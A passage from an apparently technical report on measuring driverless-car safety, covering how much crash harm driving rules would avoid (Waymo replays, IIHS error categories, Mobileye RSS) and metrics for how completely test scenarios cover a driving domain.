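Her example has a car at 15 m/s with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. All the probabilities are invented. If the car keeps its speed, the chance of hitting someone is 0.1 percent. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 percent because some pedestrians think it is letting them cross, although the impact would be less severe. Braking hard to a stop removes the risk but causes delay and discomfort. Moving 1 m sideways also removes the risk but takes the car out of its lane. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, keeping the speed is best because it breaks no other rule.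 With a stricter tolerance, the car should stop or move over, depending on how much lane deviation the rulebook allows. If the rule is based on the worst possible impact instead of the probability of one, slowing gently is the best choice at some tolerances.

The tolerance changes what counts as a violation. Suppose the car keeps its speed under the 0.1 percent rule and hits the one pedestrian in a thousand who steps out. The planning decision complied with the rule, so the crash counts against coverage. Under the original rule, which applies to what actually happened, the same crash is a violation. A developer who used the tolerant rule to count violations and the original rule to compute C would leave this crash out of both figures and report a high C and few violations.

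Tolerances also make planning harder. Wongpiromsarn notes that the existing efficient algorithms for rulebooks require average risks and scores that add up along the path. The usual clearance rule of Chang and colleagues scores only the worst moment, so its scores don't add up this way. They also tried a version that sums the shortfalls, and it changed only six preferences, so using the more convenient rule made little difference, at least in their data.

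Finally, the car has to act on what its sensors report, while Collin and colleagues insist that observers judge violations by the actual state of the world. In the RSS example at 20 m/s, suppose the front car is doing 18 m/s and the sensors overestimate its speed by 2 m/s. The required gap is then 45.1 m, but the computer calculates 40.4 m. The car follows almost 5 m too closely while its log shows no violation. Hasuo describes work on making the safety conditions tolerate such errors. The simplest way is to require a larger gap, which again reduces traffic flow. A violation rate taken from the car's log would miss every such case, so whoever measures the rate needs an independent record of the other vehicles' positions and speeds.

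## What share of bad outcomes the rules would avoid

Analysts estimate rule coverage from crashes that have happened, because they cannot directly observe the crashes that following the rules would have prevented. They take a set of crashes that represents the domain, replay each one with a rule-keeping vehicle in place of one of the drivers, and count how many no longer happen.

### Replaying a crash with one driver replaced

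In symbols, the estimate is

C ≈ Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the number of real crashes that crash i represents, and aᵢ is the share of its drivers whose replacement by a rule-keeping vehicle would have prevented it. If a car runs a red light and hits another car, and only replacing the car that ran the light would have prevented the crash, then aᵢ is 0.5. An analyst who always replaces the driver who made the mistake would enter 1 instead and get a much higher C from the same crashes.

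*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Waymo carried out such replays, and each step involves a choice that affects the result. The team first chose which crashes to replay, and used all the fatal crashes over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service. A local sample like this needs no reweighting, but it is small and may contain no example of some rare kind of crash. A national sample is larger, but anyone using it for one city has to reweight it by speed limit, road type, weather and other factors. Compared with the Phoenix area as a whole, Chandler has more fatal crashes between crossing or turning vehicles.

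An outside engineering firm reconstructed each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the cars' own data recorders. The firm didn't know who the client was or what the reconstructions were for, so it had no reason to favor Waymo. But it produced only one version of each crash, even when the evidence was thin, so the results don't account for errors in the reconstruction.

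A less obvious problem is that a simulated car can avoid a crash just by arriving at a different time. Suppose a car runs a red light and hits a driver doing 65 mph in a 45-mph zone. A simulated car that starts 200 m from the junction and keeps to the limit arrives about three seconds later than the driver did, after the other car has gone. It avoids the crash only by luck, since on another day the slower car would be the one to arrive at the wrong moment. Waymo's team corrected for this by shifting the simulated car's start so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. They then let the software drive normally from a point well before the other vehicle came within sensor range.

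Finally, the analyst has to decide how other road users behave in the simulation. In Waymo's replays, the other party takes no evasive action, even if the real one did. Drivers often brake before a crash, so this assumption usually makes the test harder than reality. However, crash files seldom record vehicles that weren't involved, so a simulated car that brakes hard or swerves usually has no vehicle behind or beside it to collide with, which probably makes the test easier.

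### Driver errors in 5,471 crashes

Sorting crashes by cause takes much less work than replaying them. In US government statistics, driver error is the final failure in the chain of events behind 94 percent of crashes. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, argued in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* that driverless cars would not necessarily prevent all of these crashes, because they will still crash if they make the same errors as people.

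They used a federal survey of 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007, weighted to represent 2,188,970 crashes nationwide, or about 400 for each one in the file. According to Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, the survey included only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which somebody called emergency medical services and at least one vehicle needed towing. It therefore leaves out minor bumps and the small hours, when drunk or sleepy drivers are probably more common. The researchers sorted the drivers' errors into five categories:

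| Category | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other kind of error | Distraction, blocked view, seeing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's speed | 17% |

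The last three rows describe the crashes that remain after removing those in the first two, and they overlap because a crash can have several causes. The researchers assumed that driverless cars would prevent every crash in the first two rows, which make up 33 percent, and that the other 67 percent could remain. Even 33 percent is generous because, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains, it requires every vehicle on the road to be self-driving, with sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. The same release describes the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had trouble identifying her, then failed to predict that she would cross and failed to avoid her.

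The 33 percent describes a car that sees everything and never gets drunk but otherwise makes the same choices as a human driver. Rules mostly govern those choices, so the 33 percent is not an estimate of C, and the planning row matters more. Speeding contributed to 23 percent of crashes, illegal manoeuvres to 15 percent, and following too closely and other aggressive driving to 3 percent each. If rules against these behaviours prevented every crash in the planning row, the total would rise to 33 + 41, or 74 percent.

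That figure could be too high, because removing one cause does not always prevent the crash. Mueller describes a 1993 Toyota Camry that was going downhill round a bend in the rain, at close to the 40-mph limit, when it slid on standing water and hit a utility pole. The investigators gave bald rear tyres as the main reason and excessive speed for the conditions as an associated factor. A rule to keep to the posted limit would have changed nothing. A rule to slow down in the wet might have helped, depending on how much slower, and a rule to check the tyres before setting off would probably have prevented the crash. Knowing only that a crash belongs to a category such as "planning and deciding" is not enough to tell which rule would have prevented it.

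The 74 percent could also be too low, since a rule requiring a larger gap before turning would prevent some of the prediction errors too. The figure applies only if all vehicles follow the rules. C would be lower because it assumes that only one does.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of driverless-car companies and advocacy groups, objected to the study's assumption that driverless cars would speed and take risks as people do. It wrote that this was "like saying that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, which quotes the remark, adds that developers are trying to avoid exactly these errors. The objection holds against anyone who reads the 33 percent as a forecast, as readers of some headlines might, but it is weaker against the researchers' actual claim that the other crashes could remain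 unless developers put safety ahead of what passengers want. Developers don't always do so. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving automation system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, as many people do.

### Describing a crash type and avoiding the crash

People often cite a much higher number, 99.4 percent, in connection with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of five driving rules. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2017), challenged critics to find an accident in which the party at fault under RSS would differ from the party people would blame by common sense. He wrote that Mobileye had found none after going through 37 types of crash, which cover 99.4 percent of some 6 million crashes.

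The types come from a government report, *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007). It covers the 5,942,000 crashes that US police reported in 2004 involving at least one car or other light vehicle, and sorts them by what the vehicles were doing just before impact, such as "lead vehicle stopped" or "running red light". Thirty-six named types account for 99.4 percent of the crashes, and a 37th type, "other", covers the rest. The 99.4 percent therefore measures how complete the list of types is and does not depend on RSS.

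Mobileye's analysis, published later as *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, does not apply RSS to every crash type on the list. RSS deals with encounters between road users, so the analysis leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects. In Najm and colleagues' figures, these types account for about 13 percent of crashes and about 21 percent of functional years lost, a measure that adds years of life lost to death and years of normal functioning lost to injury. If cars that simply run off the edge of the road also fall outside RSS, as seems likely, the shares rise to about 21 and 32 percent. A broader rule set could cover many of these crashes with rules about speed and staying in the lane.

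For the remaining types, Mobileye works out who is to blame, not whether a rule-following car would have avoided the crash. In the most common type, with 975,000 crashes a year, a vehicle hits another that has stopped ahead. RSS always blames the rear driver. A rule-following car would avoid the crash by keeping its distance if it replaced the rear driver, but it would still be hit if it replaced the front driver, who may be waiting at a red light. If each replacement is equally likely, a is about 0.5 for this type, even though RSS describes every one of these crashes and assigns the blame correctly.

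In other cases, the car that follows the rules hits someone. Mobileye gives the example of a child who runs out at 10 km/h from behind a parked car and comes into the camera's view only when the approaching car is 0.3 m away. To be sure of stopping, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, slower than walking pace, even if it passed 5 m to the side of the parked cars. Mobileye considers this too defensive and proposes that the car is not responsible if its speed was reasonable, it did not accelerate once the child appeared, it braked until the impact, and its average speed while braking was lower than the child's. A court might accept that test, but the crash would still count against C.

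Mobileye's researchers have also published a figure for crashes avoided. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposes fitting ordinary cars with a system that brakes gently whenever the driver breaks the RSS distance rules. It argues that at least 99 percent of accidents would disappear if every car had the full version and the system failed in fewer than 1 percent of dangerous situations. The researchers call the 1 percent a reasonable assumption but don't derive it from crash data. The calculation also requires failures to be no more common in dangerous situations that would end in a crash than in those that wouldn't, which is doubtful if both sensors and drivers do worst on dark, wet nights. Above all, the calculation assumes that everybody complies, as the no-collision theorem does, so the figure is not an estimate of C.

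### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's replays come closest to the definition of C, because they replace one driver at a time and leave the rest of the traffic human. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The team obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had since changed too much. The remaining 91 crashes involved 166 road users whom the software might in principle replace. The team excluded 56 of these road users for reasons such as being a motorcyclist or a pedestrian, whom a minivan can't stand in for, and another 19 because the road had no suitable map or had a speed limit above 45 mph. That left 91 drivers to replace, in 72 crashes.

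The team called the driver who made the first unexpected move the initiator, and the driver who had to react to it the responder. These labels do not assign legal fault. In each replay, Waymo's software drove, using simulated sensors with realistic range and delays. The team ran every case five times and kept the worst result.

When the software took the initiator's place, it avoided all 52 crashes because it didn't run red lights, drift out of its lane or turn across traffic without a sufficient gap, as the human initiators had. When it took the responder's place, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which the car was hit from behind, stayed the same.

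The team tested software, and a written rule set might do better or worse. Still, one of the team's breakdowns comes fairly close to measuring rule coverage. They recorded whether the software had to brake harder than 0.5 g or swerve sharply. In 72 of the 91 replays (79 percent), it avoided the crash without doing either, by keeping its distance, obeying signals, choosing safe gaps and slowing early when someone ahead behaved oddly, all of which rules can require. In another 12, it avoided the crash with an emergency manoeuvre. A rule can require that too, but whether the car succeeds depends on how fast it reacts.

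The original drivers are an easy standard to beat, since police reported that many were impaired. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore added a simulated human, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), who is sober and always looking at the danger. This model takes over from Waymo's software when a conflict begins, at the speed and position the software has chosen, so the comparison tests only reactions in an emergency. It reacts after a delay that depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without a swerve.

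Sixteen of the 39 responder cases involved such an emergency. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes, and the model avoided 10. The software removed 93 percent of the risk of serious injury in these cases, and the model removed 84 percent. Every remaining crash involved someone turning left across the car's path. In three of its six crashes, the model had not begun to react before impact.

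Together with the earlier results, these suggest that the software's benefit comes almost entirely from how it drives before an emergency or from reactions that an alert person could match. An attentive person who drove with the software's habits until the emergency would have avoided 82 of the 91 crashes, compared with 84 for the software itself. This is encouraging for rule coverage, because driving habits are the easiest part for rules to prescribe.

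In one of the 16 cases, keeping to the speed limit did not help, because the human driver in the real crash was already travelling just below it when another vehicle turned across his or her path. Waymo's software drove at the limit, and the model was given the same speed and could not brake in time. Its crash carried a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the original.

Several limitations weigh against applying these percentages elsewhere. If the 39 responder cases were a random sample, the 82 percent avoided would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 91 percent. Waymo ran the test on its own simulator. The road was dry in every case where its condition was recorded, and no case came from a freeway. The comparison with the attentive driver dates from 2022. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) published it through the engineering society SAE in April 2026 with the same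 16 conflicts and the same results, so the later date does not reflect newer evidence.

### How the fraction depends on the outcomes counted

Even with the crashes and the software fixed, the Chandler replays can give almost any figure from 79 to 100 percent:

| What counts as success | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoided without an emergency manoeuvre | All 91 | 79% |
| Crash avoided | 39 responders | 82% |
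| Crash avoided | 36 responders, leaving out hits from behind | 89% |
| Crash avoided | All 91 | 92% |
| Risk of serious injury removed | 36 responders, leaving out hits from behind | 97% |
| Crash avoided or made less severe | 88, leaving out hits from behind | 100% |

Waymo's public summary, *Replaying real life* (2021), led with the last of these. It is accurate, but "less severe" covers a wide range. In one of the four such cases, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 percent to 0.7 percent. In another, with a motorcyclist, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the estimated risk from 48 to 37 percent. Leaving out crashes in which the car is hit from behind is reasonable for judging how well the software responds, since a car waiting at a red light can do little about them. But the calculation of C has to include them, because keeping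 the rules would not prevent them.

Weighting by severity changes which rules look valuable. These are some of the types in the 2004 data of Najm and colleagues:

| Crash type | Share of crashes | Share of functional years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Loss of control without a prior action such as turning or braking | 8.9% | 17.3% |
| Animal, no prior manoeuvre | 5.1% | 0.9% |
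| Pedestrian, no prior manoeuvre | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A rule that prevented all of these pedestrian crashes would add less than one percentage point to C if the analyst counts crashes, but more than five if the analyst counts years of life lost. A rule that prevented the animal crashes would add more to C when counting crashes than when counting years lost. A developer who wanted to raise C as measured by crashes would therefore do better to work on animal crashes before pedestrian crashes.

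Harms that don't involve a crash are harder to include. San Francisco's emergency crews reported dozens of robotaxis getting in their way, and Koopman and Widen collect other examples. Cars dragged downed power lines and emergency-scene tape along the street, and one drove through roadworks into wet concrete. A line of robotaxis stopped in one district after crowds at a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile network. C leaves out all of these, however often they happen.

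An analyst could subtract the new harms from the harms avoided. In the earlier domain, with 200 injury crashes a year and a C of 0.75, the rules would avoid 150 crashes. Suppose that cars doing the same driving and keeping every rule would block an emergency vehicle 40 times a year when a person would have got out of the way. (All these numbers are invented.) If a blocked emergency vehicle counts as much as an injury crash, the net figure is (150 − 40)/200, or 0.55. If it counts a tenth as much, the net figure is (150 − 4)/200, or 0.73. There is no agreed value for that weight.

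This calculation includes an obstruction only if the car followed its rules. Koopman and Widen suggest rules that would forbid some of these obstructions. A car would have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, even if its software detects no risk of collision, and avoid any road where another robotaxi is already stuck. Under these rules, a car that blocked a fire truck would usually have broken a rule, so the incident would count toward the violation rate instead of the coverage figure.

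Driving rules cannot prevent some harms. Buses and trains are far safer per passenger-mile than cars, so a robotaxi service that takes passengers from them could increase deaths even if its cars drove as safely as people do. If an analyst counts that increase as a bad outcome, it belongs in the share that the rules would not avoid.

### Failures that human crashes don't reveal

Each case in a file of human crashes began with a person's mistake. Replaying the crashes shows whether a driverless car would make the same mistake or could cope with someone else's, but not what it would do on the many occasions when people drove without trouble and left no record. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that driverless cars may get into different conflicts and may have their own causes of crashes, which need other kinds of test.

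Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus it was following, because its software tracked the front half of the bus and disregarded the back half. Few people would make that mistake, so a sample of human crashes would rarely include it. This particular gap in the sample has little effect on C, because almost any rule set requires a car to keep clear of the vehicle ahead. The crash was a violation of that rule, so it belongs in the other measure.

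A missing rule is more serious. In another case, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of where she was, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Drivers should normally pull over after a collision, and a rule set could easily require this without requiring the car to locate the injured person first, which people rarely need to be told to do.

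Waymo's replays would probably not have exposed this gap even if the Chandler file had contained the same collision. The team measured severity from the first impact, but much of the harm in this collision came after the car had stopped. They also excluded roads that had changed since the crash, because the software needs a valid map, and did not simulate failures of individual software modules. These choices make the replays more manageable but also remove many of the conditions in which a machine is likely to fail and a person isn't.

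Koopman and Widen accept that people make all of these mistakes too, so the difference is in how often they happen. A large enough file of human crashes might contain them all, but at human rates. A rule against moving off with somebody under the car would therefore add almost nothing to C, even if driverless cars made that mistake far more often than people do.

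## How much of the domain the evidence has examined

The Chandler replays included no freeway crashes and no roads recorded as wet, so they can't show how many freeway or wet-road crashes the rules would avoid. Violation estimates have the same limitation. Suppose engineers test a car on a list of situations that make up a share s of the encounters it will have in its domain. Its overall violation probability is

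v = s·v₁ + (1 − s)·v₂,

where v₁ is the probability in the situations on the list and v₂ the probability in all others. The tests estimate only v₁. If s is 0.996 and v₁ is 1 in 10,000, then v is about 0.0001 if the car never errs off the list, and 0.0041, or 41 times as much, if it always does. Another million tests from the same list would make v₁ more precise but would hardly narrow that range. A random sample of everything the car will meet would avoid the problem, but a list of test scenarios isn't one, and neither is a summer of driving in one city.

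Scenario coverage is an attempt to measure s, or something like it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* notes that manufacturers very often cite simulated miles instead, but a million miles around the same block would cover very little of the domain. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, adopt the requirements that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100 percent should be achievable in practice. Exact speeds and positions vary endlessly, so analysts have to group scenarios into a finite number of types to meet these requirements, and the percentage depends on how they group them.

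### Counting classes in a scenario tree

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) groups scenarios with a tree of features. Some branches separate junctions from single-lane and multi-lane roads, and others add features such as a stop sign, rain or a pedestrian crossing. A logical formula determines whether each feature is present. For example, a stretch of driving counts as a junction scenario if the car is in a junction for at least 80 percent of the recorded moments. Each combination of features that the tree allows is a class, and coverage is the number of classes seen divided by the number allowed. Three independent yes-or-no features give 2³, or 8, classes, so seeing one class gives 12.5 percent coverage.

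The researchers applied this to 100 five-minute runs in a driving simulator. By treating every vehicle in turn as the test car, they obtained 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments.

| Features in the tree | Share of classes seen |
|---|---|
| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Road layout and other road users together | 48% |
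| All features | 26% |

The same driving gives a coverage of 100 percent or 26 percent, depending on how much detail the tree includes. More driving of the same kind would raise the lower figures only slowly. In the tree that combines road layout with other road users, 15 classes account for 75 percent of the segments, and the other 160 observed classes make up the rest.

A low figure can also be misleading. The full tree had 3,702 unseen classes, but some of them may be impossible or nearly impossible. The simulator's three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road that heavy traffic rarely reached. The calculation also weights every class equally, whether it occurs once a decade or every minute, so 26 percent of classes may account for almost all the encounters on those maps.

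### Covering combinations of conditions

A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to check by hand, so Schallau and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. For instance, no segment combined overtaking with a red light, or a stop sign with heavy traffic. Pairs are also much easier to cover. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have over a million full combinations but only 190 pairs. Each pair has four possible settings, which makes 760 settings to cover, and a single test covers 190 of them.

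*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) cites earlier work showing that statistical evidence requires far more scenarios than anyone can run, and notes that researchers have proposed combination coverage as a workable substitute. Its method combines the conditions in a domain with each of 21 driving behaviours, such as changing lanes or turning left across traffic. Each combination gives a family of scenarios, for example lane changes in rain at a range of speeds.

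A test set that covers every pair of conditions can still miss failures that require three at once. It could include children near stationary cars, children who step out suddenly, and sudden hazards beside stationary cars, but never a child who steps out suddenly from between stationary cars, as happened in Santa Monica.

### Filling the cells of a parameter space

Even a single class of scenario, such as "another car crosses at a junction", includes every possible speed and timing. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, divide the range of each parameter into cells and test one value per cell. They weight each cell by how often its values occur in real traffic, so coverage is the total probability of the tested cells. They suggest 99.73 percent as a possible coverage threshold, which is the share of a normal distribution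 within three standard deviations of the mean.

Testing can meet that threshold and still omit the most dangerous cells. Suppose that 20 percent of cars approach a junction at under 30 km/h, 75 percent at 30 to 50, 4.8 percent at 50 to 70, and 0.2 percent at over 70. Testing the first three cells gives 99.8 percent coverage, which is enough to pass without any tests against cars travelling faster than 70 km/h.

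Wide cells also make high coverage easier to reach. A test at 40 km/h represents the whole cell from 30 to 50 km/h, even though a driverless car that handles cross traffic at 40 may not handle it at 49. Weissensteiner and Stettinger want developers to report how much the values vary within each cell. Otherwise, a developer using wide cells could claim total coverage and appear to beat a competitor using narrower cells with slightly lower coverage.

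Narrow cells require many tests, however. Ten cells per parameter give 10,000 combinations for four parameters and 100 million for eight. Weissensteiner and Stettinger needed 83 and 76 percent fewer tests in two junction scenarios when they chose test values according to real traffic data instead of treating all values as equally likely. Their basic method assumes that the parameters are independent, but in one scenario a vehicle's heading depended strongly on its position in the lane, so they had to model heading and position together.

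A coverage figure of 100 percent applies only to the parameters the analyst chose. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 100 percent parameter-space coverage from 1,880 simulations at one T-junction that varied the car's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road. This figure doesn't include other junctions or mean that the car passed every test, since the steering manoeuvres studied avoided the collision only 81 percent of the time.

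### Accounting for all the driving data

De Gelder and colleagues also started from recorded traffic and measured how much of it their scenarios describe. They used HighD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. Treating each vehicle in turn as the test car, they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as "cut-in in front" and "approaching a slower vehicle". They then calculated four measures of coverage.

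The first measure uses tags, which are labels for details such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside in the left lane". It checks whether each tag occurs at least n times in each category:

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (n × tags × categories),

where N is the number of scenarios in a category that have a given tag, and the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. With 18 tags and ten categories there are 180 pairings. Coverage is 100 percent for n = 10, because even the rarest pairing has 12 examples. For n = 100, nine pairings fall short and coverage is about 96.6 percent. None of the tags describes weather or light, so the data could reach 100 percent without any driving in rain or darkness.

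The second measure, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, came to about 75 percent. In the remaining moments, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100 percent. De Gelder and colleagues warn that very broad categories, such as "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would also raise it to 100 percent while describing almost nothing about the driving.

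The third measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It reached 100 percent only for vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 m ahead. Extending the distance to 15 m left some vehicles out, because in a traffic jam the second vehicle ahead can be that close and no scenario category included it. Adding neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind lowered the figure substantially. The fourth measure, which also requires each vehicle to be part of a scenario for as long as it is nearby, was generally a little lower.

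High scores on all four are hard to achieve together. Adding categories accounts for more of the data but leaves rare categories with few examples of each tag. Detection errors can also raise a score, because software that wrongly detects cut-ins makes more moments count as covered.

### Why selecting by risk finds failures but not their frequency

A tester with time to examine only 200 images may prefer images of the most dangerous situations to a representative set. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing them, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). A "slice" is a group of images that share a known difficulty. Hüger used suggestions from a language model to define six slices: night, pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles, small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. Each slice has a weight that reflects factors such as how severe a missed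 hazard would be and how often the condition occurs. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, and the tester examines the images with the highest scores.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 camera images from urban driving, using a small standard pedestrian detector. Critical failures appeared in 34.0 percent of 200 images chosen at random and in 98.5 percent of the 200 images with the highest risk scores.

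Most of this increase follows from the definition of a critical failure, which is an image that belongs to at least one slice and in which the detector missed at least one pedestrian. Since 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to no slice, critical failures could be expected to make up at most about 37 percent of a random selection, even if the detector missed a pedestrian in every image. The detector failed in nearly every image that belonged to a slice, whether the tester had chosen it by risk or at random. It missed 87.3 percent of the pedestrians in the risky images and 95.5 percent in the random ones. Hüger cautions against reading the lower rate as better performance, because the two sets contain different kinds of images.

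The risk-based selection therefore gives the tester many failures to study but no estimate of how common they are. Small or distant pedestrians appeared in 83.0 percent of the selected images but in only 24.9 percent of the whole pool. The tester can't correct for this by reweighting, because the 800 images with lower scores had no chance of selection (importance sampling avoids the problem by giving every image a known chance). The detector missed someone in 197 of the 200 selected images and nobody in the other three. Its failure rate across the pool could be anywhere from 19.7 to 99.7 percent on that evidence alone. The random sample is less useful for finding failures, but it gives an estimate that 34 percent of the pool produces critical failures, give or take about six percentage points.

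Selection also can't find conditions that are missing from the pool. Only two of the 1,000 images were night scenes and only three had glare, and Hüger recommends stating such gaps alongside the results. A less visible problem is that software similar to the detector under test assigned several of the slices. If both the software and the detector overlook a pedestrian partly hidden behind a van, the image may receive a score of zero and never reach the tester.

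### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All the measures described so far need a list of types, which may be incomplete. *In the Driver's Seat*, a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding scenarios but have no reliable way to tell whether their collections are comprehensive enough.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on a similar problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains why simple frequencies don't solve it: they divide the whole probability among the types in the sample and leave nothing for the rest. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type is

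f₁ / n,

where n is the number of encounters so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If engineers record 10,000 encounters and 40 types appear only once, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent. About one in the next 250 encounters should then be of a type not on the list.

This works because, if one encounter is removed from the sample, its type is missing from the rest only if that encounter was the sole example. That is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters, so 0.4 percent is a reasonable forecast of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many types exist, which is a large advantage over the scenario tree.

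According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error of such an estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of encounters. For 10,000 encounters, this is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. The error is usually much smaller when few types appear only once, but engineers can't use the worst-case guarantee to rule out a true value of 1 percent.

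A type seen only once has barely been examined either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Good and Turing's reasoning also gives the total probability of types seen exactly k times, as (k + 1) × fₖ₊₁ / n. Suppose the 10,000 encounters include 40 types seen once, 25 seen twice and 20 seen three times. Types seen fewer than three times, including unseen ones, then make up about (40 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 20)/10,000, or 1.5 percent of encounters.

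### Deciding when to stop collecting

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat deciding when a scenario collection is complete as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers it takes to fill an album. They add an imaginary unseen scenario type with probability p to the known types, then simulate random draws until every type has appeared. Repeating this many times gives the number of draws S that is enough to see every type with a chosen confidence τ. If the real collection is larger than S and has no gaps, they conclude that no type with probability p or more is missing.

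When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the answer depends almost entirely on it. The chance of missing it in S draws is (1 − p)^S, or about e^(−pS). Setting this equal to 1 − τ gives

S ≈ −ln(1 − τ) / p.

For p = 0.0001 and 99 percent confidence, the required collection size is about 46,000. Hauer and colleagues' simulation gave 46,561 for an invented set of 45 motorway scenario types, so a collection of 50,000 would count as complete. For p = 0.00001 the simulation gave 512,982, and the same collection would be less than a tenth of the required size. Hauer and colleagues admit that p is difficult to choose in advance, so a developer who wants to stop collecting can choose a larger p.

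The rule bounds the probability of any single missing type, while Good-Turing estimates the total probability of all the missing types. For example, a thousand types with a probability of 0.00001 each make up 1 percent of encounters, but a guarantee for p = 0.0001 doesn't apply to any of them. After 50,000 encounters, about 303 of these types should have appeared exactly once, which gives a Good-Turing estimate of 0.6 percent. That matches the total probability of the roughly 607 types still unseen.

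### Categories, changing traffic and rare harm

Both methods depend on what counts as a type. If every encounter counts as "driving", a large sample contains one type that appears many times, and Good-Turing gives an estimate of zero. If two encounters must match to the centimetre to share a type, every type appears only once and the estimate is 100 percent.

The coupon-collector rule is just as sensitive. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used machine learning to sort 9,841 three-second scenes from HighD into categories. They applied the rule with p = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, changing only the number of categories:

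| Categories | Scenes needed | Are 9,841 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | Yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | No |
| 253 | 35,773 | No |

Hauer and colleagues found that the number of known types hardly mattered, but that was true only where the known types were all more common than the imaginary one. Finer sorting creates rare categories, and the simulation then has to run until those appear too. Roßberg and colleagues ran fewer simulations than the method requires, so their figures are approximate, but the difference between 3,853 and 29,986 is too large for that to explain. They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. The best a developer can do is report the result for several levels of detail and prefer categories fine enough that a car which handles one case in a category will probably handle the rest.

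Both methods also assume that encounters are independent draws from a fixed mix, and traffic violates both parts of that assumption. Ten encounters in one snowstorm can make that type look well sampled, although the developer has seen only one snowstorm. Counting days or trips instead of encounters reduces this error. A changing mix is harder to correct for. As Hauer and colleagues observe, collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. An estimate of 0.4 percent from summer driving applies to more summer driving, not to January, and a newly opened freeway route needs its own sample. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their sample of HighD scenes to contain about as many lane changes in each direction as scenes without one, so even that sample didn't have the mix of a real motorway.

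Developers can check whether the traffic mix has changed. If the estimated chance that an encounter will be of a new type is 0.4 percent, about four of the next 1,000 encounters should be of new types. If twelve are, the old sample no longer represents the traffic, and the developer should stop relying on figures based on it.

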